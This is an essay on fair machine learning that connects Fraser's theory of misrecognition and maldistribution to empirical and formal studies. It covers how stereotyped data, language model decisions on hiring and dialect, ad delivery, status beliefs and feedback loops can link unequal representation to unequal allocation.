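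Fraser replied in *Heterosexism, Misrecognition, and Capitalism* that she had never thought misrecognition "merely" cultural. She considers it as serious as maldistribution, and unjust even when it costs nobody money. She had acknowledged the economic losses of gay people, but traced these losses to the low status that law and custom gave gay people. According to Public Seminar's *On the Regulation of Sexualities* (2015), she denied that the regulation of sexuality structures the division of labour. She added that the link between the two injustices varies by society. Misrecognition automatically brings maldistribution where status decides who gets what, but capitalist markets partly separate the two.

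Part of this disagreement is about what "the economy" means. If it includes raising children, the regulation of sexuality is obviously economic, while if it means markets and wages, the link is looser. Butler's legal examples show that one rule can impose both injustices, but not that the injustices are the same. A civil partnership that gave same-sex couples every property right of marriage but not the name would end the economic exclusion and still leave them with a lower status. Describing what had changed and what hadn't requires Fraser's distinction.

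The parties agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Jacinda Swanson notes in *Recognition and Redistribution* that Young and Butler criticized Fraser on different grounds, although all three opposed reductive accounts of justice. They agreed that economic and cultural injustice are entangled, but disagreed about whether separating the two in theory helps people fight them.

### What carries over to machine learning

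Reuben Binns brought the dispute into fair ML with *Fairness in Machine Learning: Lessons from Political Philosophy* (2018). He observes that some questions of fairness aren't about how specific decisions benefit or harm specific people. For example, a state with several official languages may have a duty to represent them equally, even if no individual speaker can identify a loss. Another of his examples is gender bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. He cites Fraser and Honneth on whether such concerns are separate from distribution, but doesn't take a side.

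Binns concludes that the usual ideas of comparing impacts on groups and treating like people alike "do not apply" to representation. He suggests other goals, such as equal representation of groups in a ranking. But places in a ranking are a divisible good, and a researcher can count them like loan approvals. Young's objection applies to such a count, because an image search for "CEO" could show equal numbers of men and women and still use pictures that make the women look like assistants.

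Fraser's account of misrecognition suits software because it doesn't require anyone to be hostile. As Binns explains, some philosophers hold that discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's contempt or ill will, and a model has neither. Fraser looks instead at how institutions affect people's standing. The blind applicant who can't finish a hiring test may face no contempt from anyone, and her self-image may be unhurt, which makes the case difficult for Honneth. But if such tests are standard in hiring, she can't take part in the job market as a peer.

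The laid-off worker and the medical model that pools men and women are both counterexamples to the claim that all allocative harm stems from representational bias. Fraser would call this claim "culturalism", the mistake of treating economic injustice as merely an effect of cultural injustice.

Her two perspectives can also apply to a single fairness metric, as Binns's discussion of airport security shows. A predictive system distributes the burden of extra searches among travellers. Binns suggests that equal search rates might be appropriate even if the groups really differ in risk, because it matters to social solidarity that no group is searched too often. This reason for choosing a metric that compares burdens concerns the groups' standing.

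Other parts of the theory are harder to apply to machine learning. Misrecognition is narrower than what fair ML researchers call representational harm. Corvi and colleagues count a harm as soon as a system produces a demeaning output, whereas Fraser requires an institutionalised pattern that keeps people from participating as equals. One insulting caption would not meet her standard, but a search engine that repeated the insult to millions of people might, because she includes popular culture among the places where disrespect can become institutionalised. Researchers who adopt her standard, as Engelmann and Susser do for generative AI, have to do more than show that an output is offensive.

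Fraser's account of stigma also needs adapting. A lender that lowers its cut-off for a disadvantaged group uses an affirmative remedy, because it corrects the outcome but leaves the causes of the group's low scores in place. Welfare recipients attract hostility because other people know, or think they know, who receives the money, whereas borrowers may never learn that the lender changed its cut-off. Whether the adjustment stigmatises anyone probably depends on how visible it is, which she had no reason to consider.

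Fraser says that whether misrecognition turns into maldistribution depends on the kind of society. With software it also depends on the system, and a theory about societies cannot show what happens inside a model. Researchers therefore have to test whether a model's stereotypes change its decisions.

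## How do stereotyped representations lead to unequal allocation?

Crawford's claim includes two routes from stereotypes to unequal allocation, through a model's own associations and through people who act on its outputs. A stereotype can also affect allocation earlier, by distorting the data from which a model learns. The evidence for these three routes differs in kind and strength, and most of it comes from simulations that did not affect anyone's employment.

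### Stereotypes in the training data

Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, worked out mathematically how stereotyped data can lead to unequal decisions. They treat stereotyping as a distortion of the record, which opens a gap between what people are like and what the data show. In their main model, someone judges a group by one of its members, the *exemplar*, and sees everyone else in the group as closer to that person than they really are. If p is a member's true position, c is the exemplar's and α is the strength of the stereotype, the recorded position is

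p′ = (1 − α)p + αc.

When α is 0, the record is accurate, and when it is 1, every member of the group looks exactly like the exemplar. The majority's records stay as they are.

Suppose a candidate merits a score of 80, but her group's exemplar merits 50. If α, the weight given to the exemplar, is 0.4, her recorded score is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68, and she fails a cut-off of 70. Majority candidates who merit 70 pass, but members of her group have to merit more than 83. A high-scoring exemplar has the opposite effect. If the exemplar merited 90, a candidate who merited only 60 would pass with a recorded score of 72.

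Abbasi and colleagues also use a second model, taken from economics, in which people exaggerate whatever trait distinguishes a group from everyone else. If 60% of a group are good at maths, compared with 40% of other people, the formula turns the 60% into a perceived 77% at the weakest setting in their experiments. They suggest that this error enters when people collect data, for instance when police officers who expect crime from a minority record more crime in that group. The exemplar error is more likely to enter when developers choose features, because leaving out the facts that distinguish people makes them look more alike.

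The researchers then examined how these distortions affect three standard methods. For classification, they used naive Bayes, which finds the most probable label by multiplying the probabilities of separate features. They showed algebraically where an exaggerated probability enters the product and can change the label. They also invented data on 2,000 people, in which being good at maths helped a person get a job interview. As they strengthened the stereotype that Asians are good at maths, the classifier selected more Asians, while its results for everyone else stayed the same.

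Linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Abbasi and colleagues derived how the weights change when the exemplar error affects one feature. One part of the change is proportional to α, and another grows with its square. In their experiment, the exemplar was the person with the worst outcome, and predictions for the stereotyped group fell steadily as α rose. The weights hardly changed, because the researchers had recalculated everyone's outcomes from the distorted features. The model fitted its data well even though the data described people inaccurately. A developer who tested such a model on held-back records would find nothing wrong, because those records have the same distortion.

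The evidence on clustering, which sorts similar cases together, comes from an experiment, not a formal analysis. At first, each of the two natural clusters contained members of both social groups. Strong stereotyping drew members of one social group together, making the clusters less mixed. Clustering doesn't itself allocate anything, but a company could use a cluster to decide which customers receive an offer.

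This shows that a learning method can produce unequal outcomes from distorted data even if the method itself is unbiased. The stereotyped group is not necessarily the one disadvantaged, since that depends on the stereotype.

The proposed repair depends on the strong assumption that the groups' true scores are nearly alike. Suppose the majority averages 70, the minority's recorded average is 62 and the exemplar is at 50. If the two groups really have the same average, α must be 0.4, and undoing the shift restores the candidate's 68 to 80. In practice the exemplar is unknown too, so the method looks for the weakest stereotype that could explain the gap. But if the minority's true average is 62, perhaps because its members went to worse schools, the records were accurate, and the same repair gives 80 to a candidate who merits 68. Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail.

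The researchers used only synthetic data, so the allocations were simulated, and they added the stereotypes themselves. They also note that nobody had tested the exemplar formula against how people actually stereotype, although the model from economics had some support from experiments.

Real training data do contain stereotypes. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. The women shown were consistently younger than the men, although census figures show no systematic age difference between women and men in the American workforce. The gap was 6.5 years on the film site IMDb and about five years in UTK, a collection of faces that researchers assembled to train machine learning systems. Because the celebrities' real ages are known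 on IMDb, the gap there must come from whose pictures appear and when they were taken, not from misjudged ages.

### Associations inside the model

Guilbeault and colleagues then tested whether a language model applies the same association to job applicants. In June 2024 they had GPT-4o mini, a model then available in ChatGPT, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. Each prompt gave the applicant a male or female name, with the names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience.

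The model then scored these résumés, and several thousand others it had generated, from 1 to 100. Scores rose with age, more for men than for women, and older men scored highest. So the model generated shorter careers for women and then scored shorter careers lower. The effect was small, however. With occupation and name held constant, each year of age raised the score by about 0.04 points, which could matter only in a very close ranking. The pattern also reversed among young applicants, with women scoring higher than men. This was a simulation, and real applicants supply their own career histories, so the generated careers would matter most if an applicant let a model draft the résumé and didn't correct it.

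In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) measured stereotypes and decisions in the same models, which few studies do. They adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave tweets in African American English (AAE) and in standard American English to 12 versions of five language models, the newest of which was GPT-4. No prompt mentioned race. Of the AAE tweets, 2,019 had standard English translations, so that only the dialect differed ("they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real").

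The researchers measured stereotypes by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to various adjectives as descriptions of the writer. The adjectives most strongly tied to African American English included "lazy" and "stupid", and most closely matched the stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in 1933. When asked about African Americans by name, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives.

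The simulated decisions went the same way:

- Models were less likely to associate AAE writers with any occupation. The jobs they did link to AAE, such as cook and guard, had less prestige than those they linked to standard English, such as professor and economist.
- In imaginary trials where a tweet by the defendant was the only evidence, models favoured conviction for 68.7% of AAE texts and 62.1% of standard English texts.
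- When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they favoured death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of AAE texts and 22.8% of standard English texts.

Further tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that the models weren't simply reacting to unfamiliar writing. Making models larger didn't reduce the bias, nor did training them on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. GPT-3.5, which had this training, described African Americans much more favourably than its predecessor GPT-3, but its stereotypes about people who wrote in AAE were no weaker.

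Courts don't decide cases based on a tweet, so the percentages can't predict how many defendants would be harmed. The job test also measured how strongly a model linked a writer to the name of an occupation, which is different from choosing between two applicants. More fundamentally, Hofmann and colleagues showed that dialect changes both the adjectives and the decisions, but not that the stereotype causes the decisions. A model could have learned the two responses to AAE separately. To test this, a researcher would have to change how a model depicts a person, keep everything else about that person fixed, and see whether the decision changes.

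### Do newer models do the same?

In the most extensive recent test of hiring decisions, the old pattern has mostly disappeared or reversed. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied the design of field experiments in which economists send employers matched applications under different names. They took about 6,000 real job postings and wrote pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically white. They then asked fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, to answer yes or no on whether each candidate should get a phone interview. The allocation was simulated, since no employer used the answers.

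GPT-3.5, the oldest model, answered yes for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while the newer models either favoured women or showed no gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap by race or gender.

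Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later rounds of training first overcorrected the bias and then moved towards neutrality. This is plausible, but the researchers tested only one model from before 2024 and did not compare models before and after such training.

More realistic hiring prompts can produce larger gaps between demographic groups. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added company names, descriptions of workplace culture and instructions to accept only the best candidates to their prompts. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Telling the models to avoid bias had worked in simpler tests, but it no longer removed the gap.

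They had more success by intervening inside the models. A language model represents text as numbers, and certain patterns in those numbers track the race or gender of the person described. Neutralising those patterns cut the gaps to less than 2.5% in every test and usually to less than 1%, so the simulated decisions depended on how the models represented race and gender. But representing an applicant as Black is different from associating a stereotype with Black applicants, so this result doesn't settle the question of cause either.

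A November 2026 experiment comes closer to settling the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into 12 versions, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Work history, education and skills stayed the same, but the name, title, pronouns and some of the wording changed. For example, a woman might be described as an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", and the corresponding man as a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". Five mostly older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior one.

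The male versions had the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1% to 2.8%. The difference was $899 when GPT-4o mini acted as an ordinary recruiter. The researchers then used 300 of the résumés and four of the models to separate the effect of the wording from that of the name, title and pronouns. Masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four.

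In this experiment, the way a résumé describes a person changes the salary a model suggests, even when the person's record is identical. People describe men and women differently in much this way, for example in letters of recommendation. The phrases may carry real information, because a technical lead may earn more than a people manager. But if employers and referees choose them partly by gender, that information is distorted, much as in Abbasi and colleagues' model. The salaries were estimates that nobody was actually paid.

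These findings are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, who varied only names and asked about interviews. A model can recommend women for interviews more often and still suggest paying them less. The results for names may not hold for subtler cues. A name is a fairly obvious sign of race, and Hofmann and colleagues found that training had improved how models responded to open mentions of race but not to dialect.

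Recent studies show that language models still treat African American English (AAE) as something to correct. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested favoured standard English continuations, even after a passage in AAE. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that AAE makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in some major training sets, and that reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training, are often less accurate on AAE text. Neither paper repeats the earlier tests on jobs and criminal sentences, and it is uncertain whether the gaps those tests found persist in current models.

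### Who sees a job advertisement

The decisions so far were all simulated, but in *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) observed a real allocation by spending more than $8,500 on Facebook ads and recording who saw them. When Facebook can show someone an ad, it holds an auction among advertisers who want to reach that person. The winner depends partly on the bids and partly on Facebook's estimate of how relevant each ad is to that person.

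The researchers ran one ad about bodybuilding and another about cosmetics, with the same budget and no restriction by gender. With blank pictures and no text, the ads differed only in the website they linked to, and men made up 48% of the viewers for bodybuilding and 40% for cosmetics. Adding a headline and text made little difference. Adding the pictures changed the audiences to over 75% men for bodybuilding and over 90% women for cosmetics. In another run, the researchers swapped the two ads' pictures after six and a half hours. The audiences reversed within an hour, although men and women had not significantly changed how often they clicked.

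This suggested that Facebook's software was reacting to the pictures themselves. To test this, the researchers made pictures likely to appeal to men or to women 98% transparent. Users saw a white square, but the file still contained the picture's data. When the ads could go to anyone in the United States, men made up 58% of the audience for the invisible "masculine" pictures and 44% for the "feminine" ones. Users couldn't see any difference between the pictures, so an automatic classifier almost certainly caused the gap.

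The same happened with ads for jobs. Ali and colleagues targeted ads for 11 occupations at the same audience, with links to listings on a real job site. The lumber ads reached people who were over 90% male and over 70% white, while the janitor ads reached people who were over 65% female and over 75% Black. The ads differed in text and links as well as pictures, so the pictures may not explain the whole gap. The study didn't track who applied or who was hired. Facebook allocated the chance to learn of an opening, which is a real opportunity even if it is worth less than a job.

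Whether a stereotype caused Facebook to show men and women different job ads depends on how Facebook estimates relevance, which outsiders cannot inspect. If the estimate reflects what men and women have clicked on before, it may be accurate on average, but it would still be unfair to a woman who wants to work in forestry because it treats her as a typical woman. She can't easily correct the mistake, since she doesn't know which ads she missed.

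Ali and colleagues also found unequal delivery unrelated to how an ad depicted people. When they ran identical ads with different budgets, men made up over 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest. This is probably because reaching women costs more, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions for them. An employer with a small budget could therefore reach too few women whatever picture it used. This is a further counterexample to the claim that all allocative harm comes from representation.

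### People who see the outputs

In Crawford's example of the arrest advertisements, the output leads to unequal allocation only if it changes what an employer believes and that belief changes the employer's decision. The experiments on AI-generated and online images mostly test the effect on belief.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, for photographs of a financial manager. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures, though men of all races hold only 44% of these jobs in the United States. Participants chose the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups. After doing this 100 times, they saw the generated pictures in sets of three, each set for a second and a half, and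 then repeated the task.

Participants chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% of the time afterwards. A control group, which saw abstract patterns instead, went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The generated pictures therefore changed people's judgements after very brief exposure, though the study did not test how long the change lasted.

Participants were asked who probably had the job, not who should get it, so this was not even a simulated allocation. They also knew that the pictures were meant to show financial managers. Someone who took them as evidence about the profession could reasonably have changed their answer, and the fault would lie in the pictures rather than in that person's reasoning. Still, a recruiter with a mistaken idea of who does a job could easily misjudge who would fit it.

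Guilbeault and colleagues tried to connect images with hiring. They asked 459 Americans to search Google for pictures of either occupations or unrelated things, such as apples. Participants also estimated the average age of people in various occupations. Those who picked an image of a woman gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who picked an image of a man for the same occupation. Picking an image of a woman lowered the estimate by 1.75 years, and picking an image of a man raised it by 0.64 years, compared with the group that searched for unrelated things.

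The evidence about hiring is weaker. Participants in the control group, who had not seen the pictures of occupations, recommended hiring younger people for occupations they associated with women and older people for those they associated with men. Their answers show that beliefs about gender and the ideal age for a job are correlated, but not that a Google search changes whom people would hire. The hiring preferences were also hypothetical.

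There is better evidence that real employers act on what they associate with a group. Keita and colleagues cite a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered employers' contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. These were real allocation decisions, but no software had depicted the applicants. Each half of Crawford's example therefore has some support, but none of these experiments tests whether a machine's depiction leads a real employer to reject an applicant.

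People may give extra weight to an output because it comes from a machine. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw another person's answer. When it disagreed with theirs, they changed their minds 11% of the time if they knew it came from a person, and 32% of the time if they were told it came from an AI system. In a related task, participants underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them.

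Hiring recommendations can have a much larger effect than pictures. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in workplace uses of language models, describes a study in which people chose between job candidates. Without AI, they chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates, but with recommendations from a racially biased system, they picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Because a recommendation already ranks the applicants, the study is evidence that people adopt a system's unequal allocation, but not that a stereotyped picture or description would lead them to allocate unequally themselves.

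## How does unequal allocation shape representation, and does the loop grow?

People who see one group hold most of the money and good jobs tend to conclude that its members are more capable. Stereotypes can therefore result from unequal allocation as well as cause it. Machine learning adds another route from allocation to stereotype, because developers train models on records of who got what. If each harm contributes to the other, they form a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes part of its later input. Such a loop can sustain an inequality, or slow its decline, without making it grow. There is much less evidence for growth than for the individual links.

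### From unequal pay to beliefs about competence

Sociologists call inequality in esteem and respect *status*, to distinguish it from inequality in money or power. The sociologist Cecilia Ridgeway developed status construction theory to explain how a meaningless difference between people becomes a source of status. Suppose a town consists of reds and blues, and the blues tend to be richer. When a red and a blue work on a problem together, the blue's resources make her look more capable. After enough meetings like this, both reds and blues associate competence with being blue.

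*How Do Status Beliefs Develop?* (1998), by Ridgeway and colleagues, tested the theory on pairs of people of the same sex who differed in pay and in one trivial attribute. Both men and women came to believe that people with the better-paid partner's attribute had higher status. Low-paid participants believed this too, so it wasn't simply loyalty to their own group. A second experiment suggested that the hierarchy within the pair, which followed pay, pressured participants to accept the belief.

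People can accept such a belief without thinking it is true. Ridgeway's (2018) lecture *Understanding the Nature of Status Inequality* describes it as a belief about what "most people" think, and that can be enough to change a decision. Someone choosing a police chief may think the woman is a slightly better candidate but still pick the man because he will be easier to "sell" to everyone else.

Status beliefs can form even when people are paid equally. Ridgeway and Erickson (2000), in *Creating and spreading status beliefs*, produced them by putting equally paid people from different made-up categories into leading or subordinate positions. People could also "teach" a belief by treating someone according to it, and bystanders picked it up. Walker, Webster and Bianchi (2011), in *Testing the spread of status value theory*, examined how status spreads by association. An office bathroom key,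 for instance, acquires status if only executives get one. In their study, linking a neutral label directly to advantages such as education and income gave the label status, even without an example of a person who had both the label and the advantages. That finding probably matters more for software, since a picture or caption can make such a link for a viewer who never meets anyone from the group.

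Once a status belief exists, it no longer depends on the money that produced it. In *Why Status Matters for Inequality*, Ridgeway (2014) describes a male and a female leader with the same position and resources. The man has more influence because people see him as slightly more capable. Small advantages like this add up across meetings, classrooms and promotions, and help produce the next unequal division of resources. But Ridgeway says that changing material conditions "push back" against status beliefs and may erode them, so the theory doesn't predict that inequality must keep growing.

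Ridgeway's theory explains why one group seems generally better than another, while social role theory, associated with the psychologist Alice Eagly, explains why groups acquire particular stereotypes. According to Northwestern University's *How Group Stereotypes Are Changed by Changing the Roles*, people infer a group's traits from the roles in which they see it overrepresented. If most nurses they see are women, and nursing calls for kindness, they conclude that women are kind. Eagly and Steffen suggested that some beliefs about race may likewise come from noticing that racial groups differ in social class.

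With real groups, it is hard to tell whether the jobs people do shaped the stereotype, since the stereotype may have steered them into those jobs. Koenig and Eagly, in *Evidence for the Social Role Theory of Stereotype Content*, started from people's beliefs about the jobs that real groups typically do. Their later experiments, in *Typical Roles and Intergroup Relations Shape Stereotypes* (2019), avoided this problem by using fictional groups. According to Contexts' *Role, Status or Cooperation?*, participants read about groups of warriors and caretakers, or hunters and healers, and then rated their typical members. The roles affected the ratings even when participants also knew each group's status and how cooperative it was, and that information had its own effect.

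The experiments show that an unequal division of pay or work is enough to create a stereotype where none existed. We can't infer from them how much of any real stereotype comes from such inequality, because people enter real workplaces with prior ideas about groups such as women and Black people.

### How a belief can make itself true

The participants who ranked blues above reds were wrong, since the categories meant nothing. Economists have described a worse case, in which employers are right about a group only because of how they treat it. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, imagine two groups of workers, B and W, with the same abilities. Their model has four steps:

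1. Each worker decides whether to acquire a skill. The cost varies from person to person, but in the same way in both groups.
2. An employer sees a worker's group and an imperfect test score, but can't see the skill itself. The smaller the share π of a group that the employer believes to be skilled, the higher the pass mark s that its members must reach to get the better job.
3. Workers acquire the skill if it costs less than ω[F<sub>u</sub>(s) − F<sub>q</sub>(s)]. Here ω is the value of the better job, and F<sub>u</sub>(s) and F<sub>q</sub>(s) are the chances that an unskilled and a skilled worker fall short of the pass mark. The bracket is therefore how much the skill improves a worker's chance of the job.
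4. The employer's belief survives if the share of workers who acquire the skill matches it:

π = G(ω[F<sub>u</sub>(s) − F<sub>q</sub>(s)]),

where G(c) is the share of workers whose cost is at most c, and s is the pass mark that employers choose when they believe π.

This equation can have several solutions, so employers may believe that a large share of W's and a small share of B's are skilled, and find both beliefs confirmed. The following numbers are invented, but they fit an example in the paper where the test result is pass, fail or unclear. Skilled workers pass 30% of the time, unskilled workers fail 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. The better job is worth 1 to a worker, and the cost of acquiring the skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across workers. Promoting an unskilled worker loses the employer twice what promoting a skilled one earns, so the employer promotes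 people with unclear results only if it expects more than two-thirds of them to be skilled.

Suppose employers believe that 80% of W's are skilled. Then 93% of the W's with unclear results are skilled, and employers promote them. A skilled W is sure of the job and an unskilled one has a 20% chance, so the skill raises a W's chance by 80 percentage points, and 80% of W's acquire it, as employers believed. Suppose employers also believe that only 30% of B's are skilled. Then just 60% of the B's with unclear results are skilled, and employers don't promote them. A skilled B has a 30% chance of the job and an unskilled one has none, so the skill raises a B's chance by only 30 percentage points, and 30% of B's acquire it, again as employers believed.

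No single employer can break this pattern. Workers don't know which employer they will meet, so one firm's fairer pass mark gives them little reason to train. The employers are wrong only if they think the difference is innate. A machine learning model could repeat that mistake. Abbasi and colleagues studied data that described a stereotyped group inaccurately. Here the records would be accurate, so a model trained on them would correctly predict that fewer B's are skilled, and checking the data for errors would find none.

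### When affirmative action removes the stereotype

Coate and Loury then ask what happens if the government makes employers promote the same share of each group. Fair ML researchers call this rule demographic parity. The government can't require the same pass mark for everyone, because it can't see all the information employers use.

The policy is certain to remove the stereotype if a lower pass mark always leads to more promotions, even after workers have adjusted how much they train. Employers can then promote the two groups at equal rates only by using equal pass marks. Equal pass marks give both groups the same reason to train, so employers come to hold the same belief about each, and the government can end the policy without undoing its effect. As a rough guide, Coate and Loury expect this where the test reveals little about who is skilled, or where the skill is a poor investment for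 the average worker even at the pass mark that most encourages training. The outcome isn't always good, because employers may come to hold equal beliefs by thinking less of W's than before.

In other conditions the policy entrenches the stereotype. With the same invented numbers, but with B's making up a tenth of all workers, employers promote 84% of W's. To match that rate, they promote every B who passes or gets an unclear result, and about 71% of those who fail. A B who expects this has less reason to train, because she will probably get the job anyway. The share of skilled B's falls from 30% to 23%, employers have to become more lenient still, and the share settles at 20%. Both groups now get the better job equally often, but employers correctly believe that fewer B's are skilled than before. If the government ended the policy, the share would go back to 30% and B's would lose most of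 their promotions.

Coate and Loury call this a "patronizing" equilibrium. It depends partly on the B's being a small minority, since employers might otherwise find it cheaper to promote fewer W's. In Fraser's example, welfare payments also divided resources more fairly but lowered the standing of the people they helped. She blamed public resentment, whereas here the cause is a weaker incentive to train.

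The incentive also explains why Coate and Loury prefer to pay disadvantaged workers who reach better jobs rather than the firms that promote them. A reward to workers makes training more worthwhile at any pass mark, while a large subsidy to firms can lower the pass mark so far that training is no longer worthwhile. The exception is a group from which employers promote nobody. Its members will ignore even a large reward because they don't expect to get it, and affirmative action may then be the only way to start changing this.

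Affirmative action did better in a laboratory test than in theory. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) easily reproduced the outcome in which the stereotype disappears, but not the patronising equilibrium, because participants invested in skills more than the model predicts. The researchers attribute this to a "certainty effect", the tendency to give extra weight to certain outcomes. The patronising equilibrium is therefore a reason to check how a policy affects training and beliefs, but it is weak evidence that real policies backfire.

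### How past allocations become depictions

Machine learning can turn an allocation into a depiction without anyone forming a belief, a step that both the sociological and the economic accounts require. If a company promotes mostly men, most of the photographs, staff biographies and news stories about its managers will depict men. Developers collect this material, and a model trained on it draws a manager as a man. Unequal allocation can also leave gaps in the record. A bank that rejects most applicants from a neighbourhood never learns how many of them would have repaid, so it has little evidence for correcting a low estimate of their creditworthiness in its next model.

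*Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022) looked for influence in both directions. In August 2021, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of each of 37 countries, using a service that made the computer appear to be there. The researchers chose "person" because many languages have separate words for a male and a female doctor, whereas the Spanish *la persona* covers everyone. The assistant counted the men and women in the first 100 results, and the researchers compared the counts with the World Economic Forum's Global Gender Gap Index, which covers economic opportunity, education, health and political power.

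More unequal countries had a higher proportion of men in their results. The correlation was 0.47, and 0.50 when another assistant repeated the exercise in 52 countries three months later. Adjusting for the share of women in each population made little difference. Inequality may well have shaped the pictures, but the correlation doesn't prove it, since a third factor could affect both. The inequality index also measures more than the division of jobs and money. The picture counts were unstable too, with a correlation of only 0.60 between the two rounds for the 30 countries in both.

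In the experimental half of the study, Vlasceanu and Amodio showed 130 Americans made-up pages of Google results for four obscure trades: chandler, draper, peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Few participants would have known whether men or women usually did these jobs. Each page showed either 90% men, the proportion found in Hungary and Turkey, or equal numbers of men and women, as in Iceland and Finland.

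Before seeing the pages, participants tended to guess that a man did each job. Afterwards, they named a woman 58% of the time for trades with balanced pages and 31% for trades with mostly male pages. They then chose between a man and a woman applying for the job, based on photographs, and picked the woman about 24 percentage points more often after a balanced page than after a mostly male one. The change in their idea of who typically does the job statistically accounted for 66% of this difference. This comes closer than the language model tests to showing that a stereotype affects decisions, although the researchers varied only the pictures and not the belief itself.

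In this experiment, the balanced pages reversed participants' existing bias, while the mostly male pages did not significantly change their guesses. Another experiment, with 137 people, compared pages of 90% men with pages of 70% women, the proportion found in Belgium. The mostly male pages shifted guesses toward men, but the mostly female pages shifted them further toward women. In a final experiment with 128 people, hiring choices also followed the pictures. Pictures that influence hiring can therefore weaken a stereotype at least as readily as they strengthen one.

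Vlasceanu and Amodio describe their results as "suggesting a cycle", and the evidence supports little more than that. Participants knew almost nothing about the trades and chose between applicants from photographs, so they had unusually little other information to weigh against the search images. No one was actually hired, and the study didn't track whether hiring decisions affected a country's gender gap or its later search results.

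### Mirroring an inequality and exaggerating it

Whether the loop increases inequality depends partly on whether a system depicts an unequal world as it is or as even more unequal. In *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026) could measure the difference for parliaments because the number of women in them is public. In August 2023, they searched Google Images for 84 legislative chambers in 56 countries and used face-analysis software to count the men and women pictured. On average, women made up 29.2% of the people in images for lower or single chambers and 28.1% for upper chambers, compared with the 26.7% of parliamentary seats they held worldwide.

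The pictures showed far fewer women than men, but on average they didn't exaggerate the imbalance. They underrepresented women relative to their seats in 20 chambers, including the US Senate, overrepresented them in 21, and showed no significant difference in the rest. Chambers with more women also had more women in their pictures, with correlations of 0.38 for lower chambers and 0.57 for upper ones. In a larger audit of 11 countries in 2024, each extra percentage point of seats held by women went with half a percentage point more women in the pictures. These are also correlations, but the causal explanation is much simpler than for "person", because photographs of a parliament mostly show its members.

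Even an accurate representation of who holds office can hold back change if voters learn from it that women don't win. Rohrbach and colleagues showed 607 Americans and Britons search results with either equal numbers of men and women or about nine men for every woman. Those who saw the male-dominated results underestimated women's share of seats by 10.9 percentage points, while those who saw the balanced results were almost exactly right on average. The lower estimates were associated with slightly lower ratings of women's chances of being elected, by 0.17 on a scale from −5 to 5. In a further experiment with 781 Americans, results that left out non-white politicians had similar effects on estimates for those politicians.

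Some voters avoid a candidate they like because they think other people won't vote for her, much like the person choosing a police chief. The search results could reinforce that belief. But the researchers deliberately used results more skewed than those they had found on Google, so ordinary searches probably have a smaller effect than the ones in the experiment.

### Models that learn from other models

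The depictions now enter the training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) gives the example of an image-tagging model whose tags go online with the photographs. Developers who later collect data from the internet pick up the model's tags along with those that people wrote. Google researchers worried enough about this to watermark their translation software's output so they could recognise it later.

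In the paper's mathematical analysis, such a loop stays stable if the model is well calibrated, meaning here that its outputs are about as biased as its training data. A larger share of data from people also helps keep it stable. Suppose that women are 60% of the nurses in captions written by people, and that a captioning model always raises that share by five percentage points over its training data. If each new data set consists entirely of the last model's captions, the share in the data rises to 65%, then 70%, and so on. If people write half of every new data set, the share in the data approaches 65% and levels off.

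*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found that disparities between demographic groups widened when language models were repeatedly retrained on machine-written text. The experiments used Bias in Bios, a data set of short biographies, and the disparities widened most when models kept training on their own output. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, sometimes improved at the same time, so a developer who watched only the usual measures of quality could miss the growing bias.

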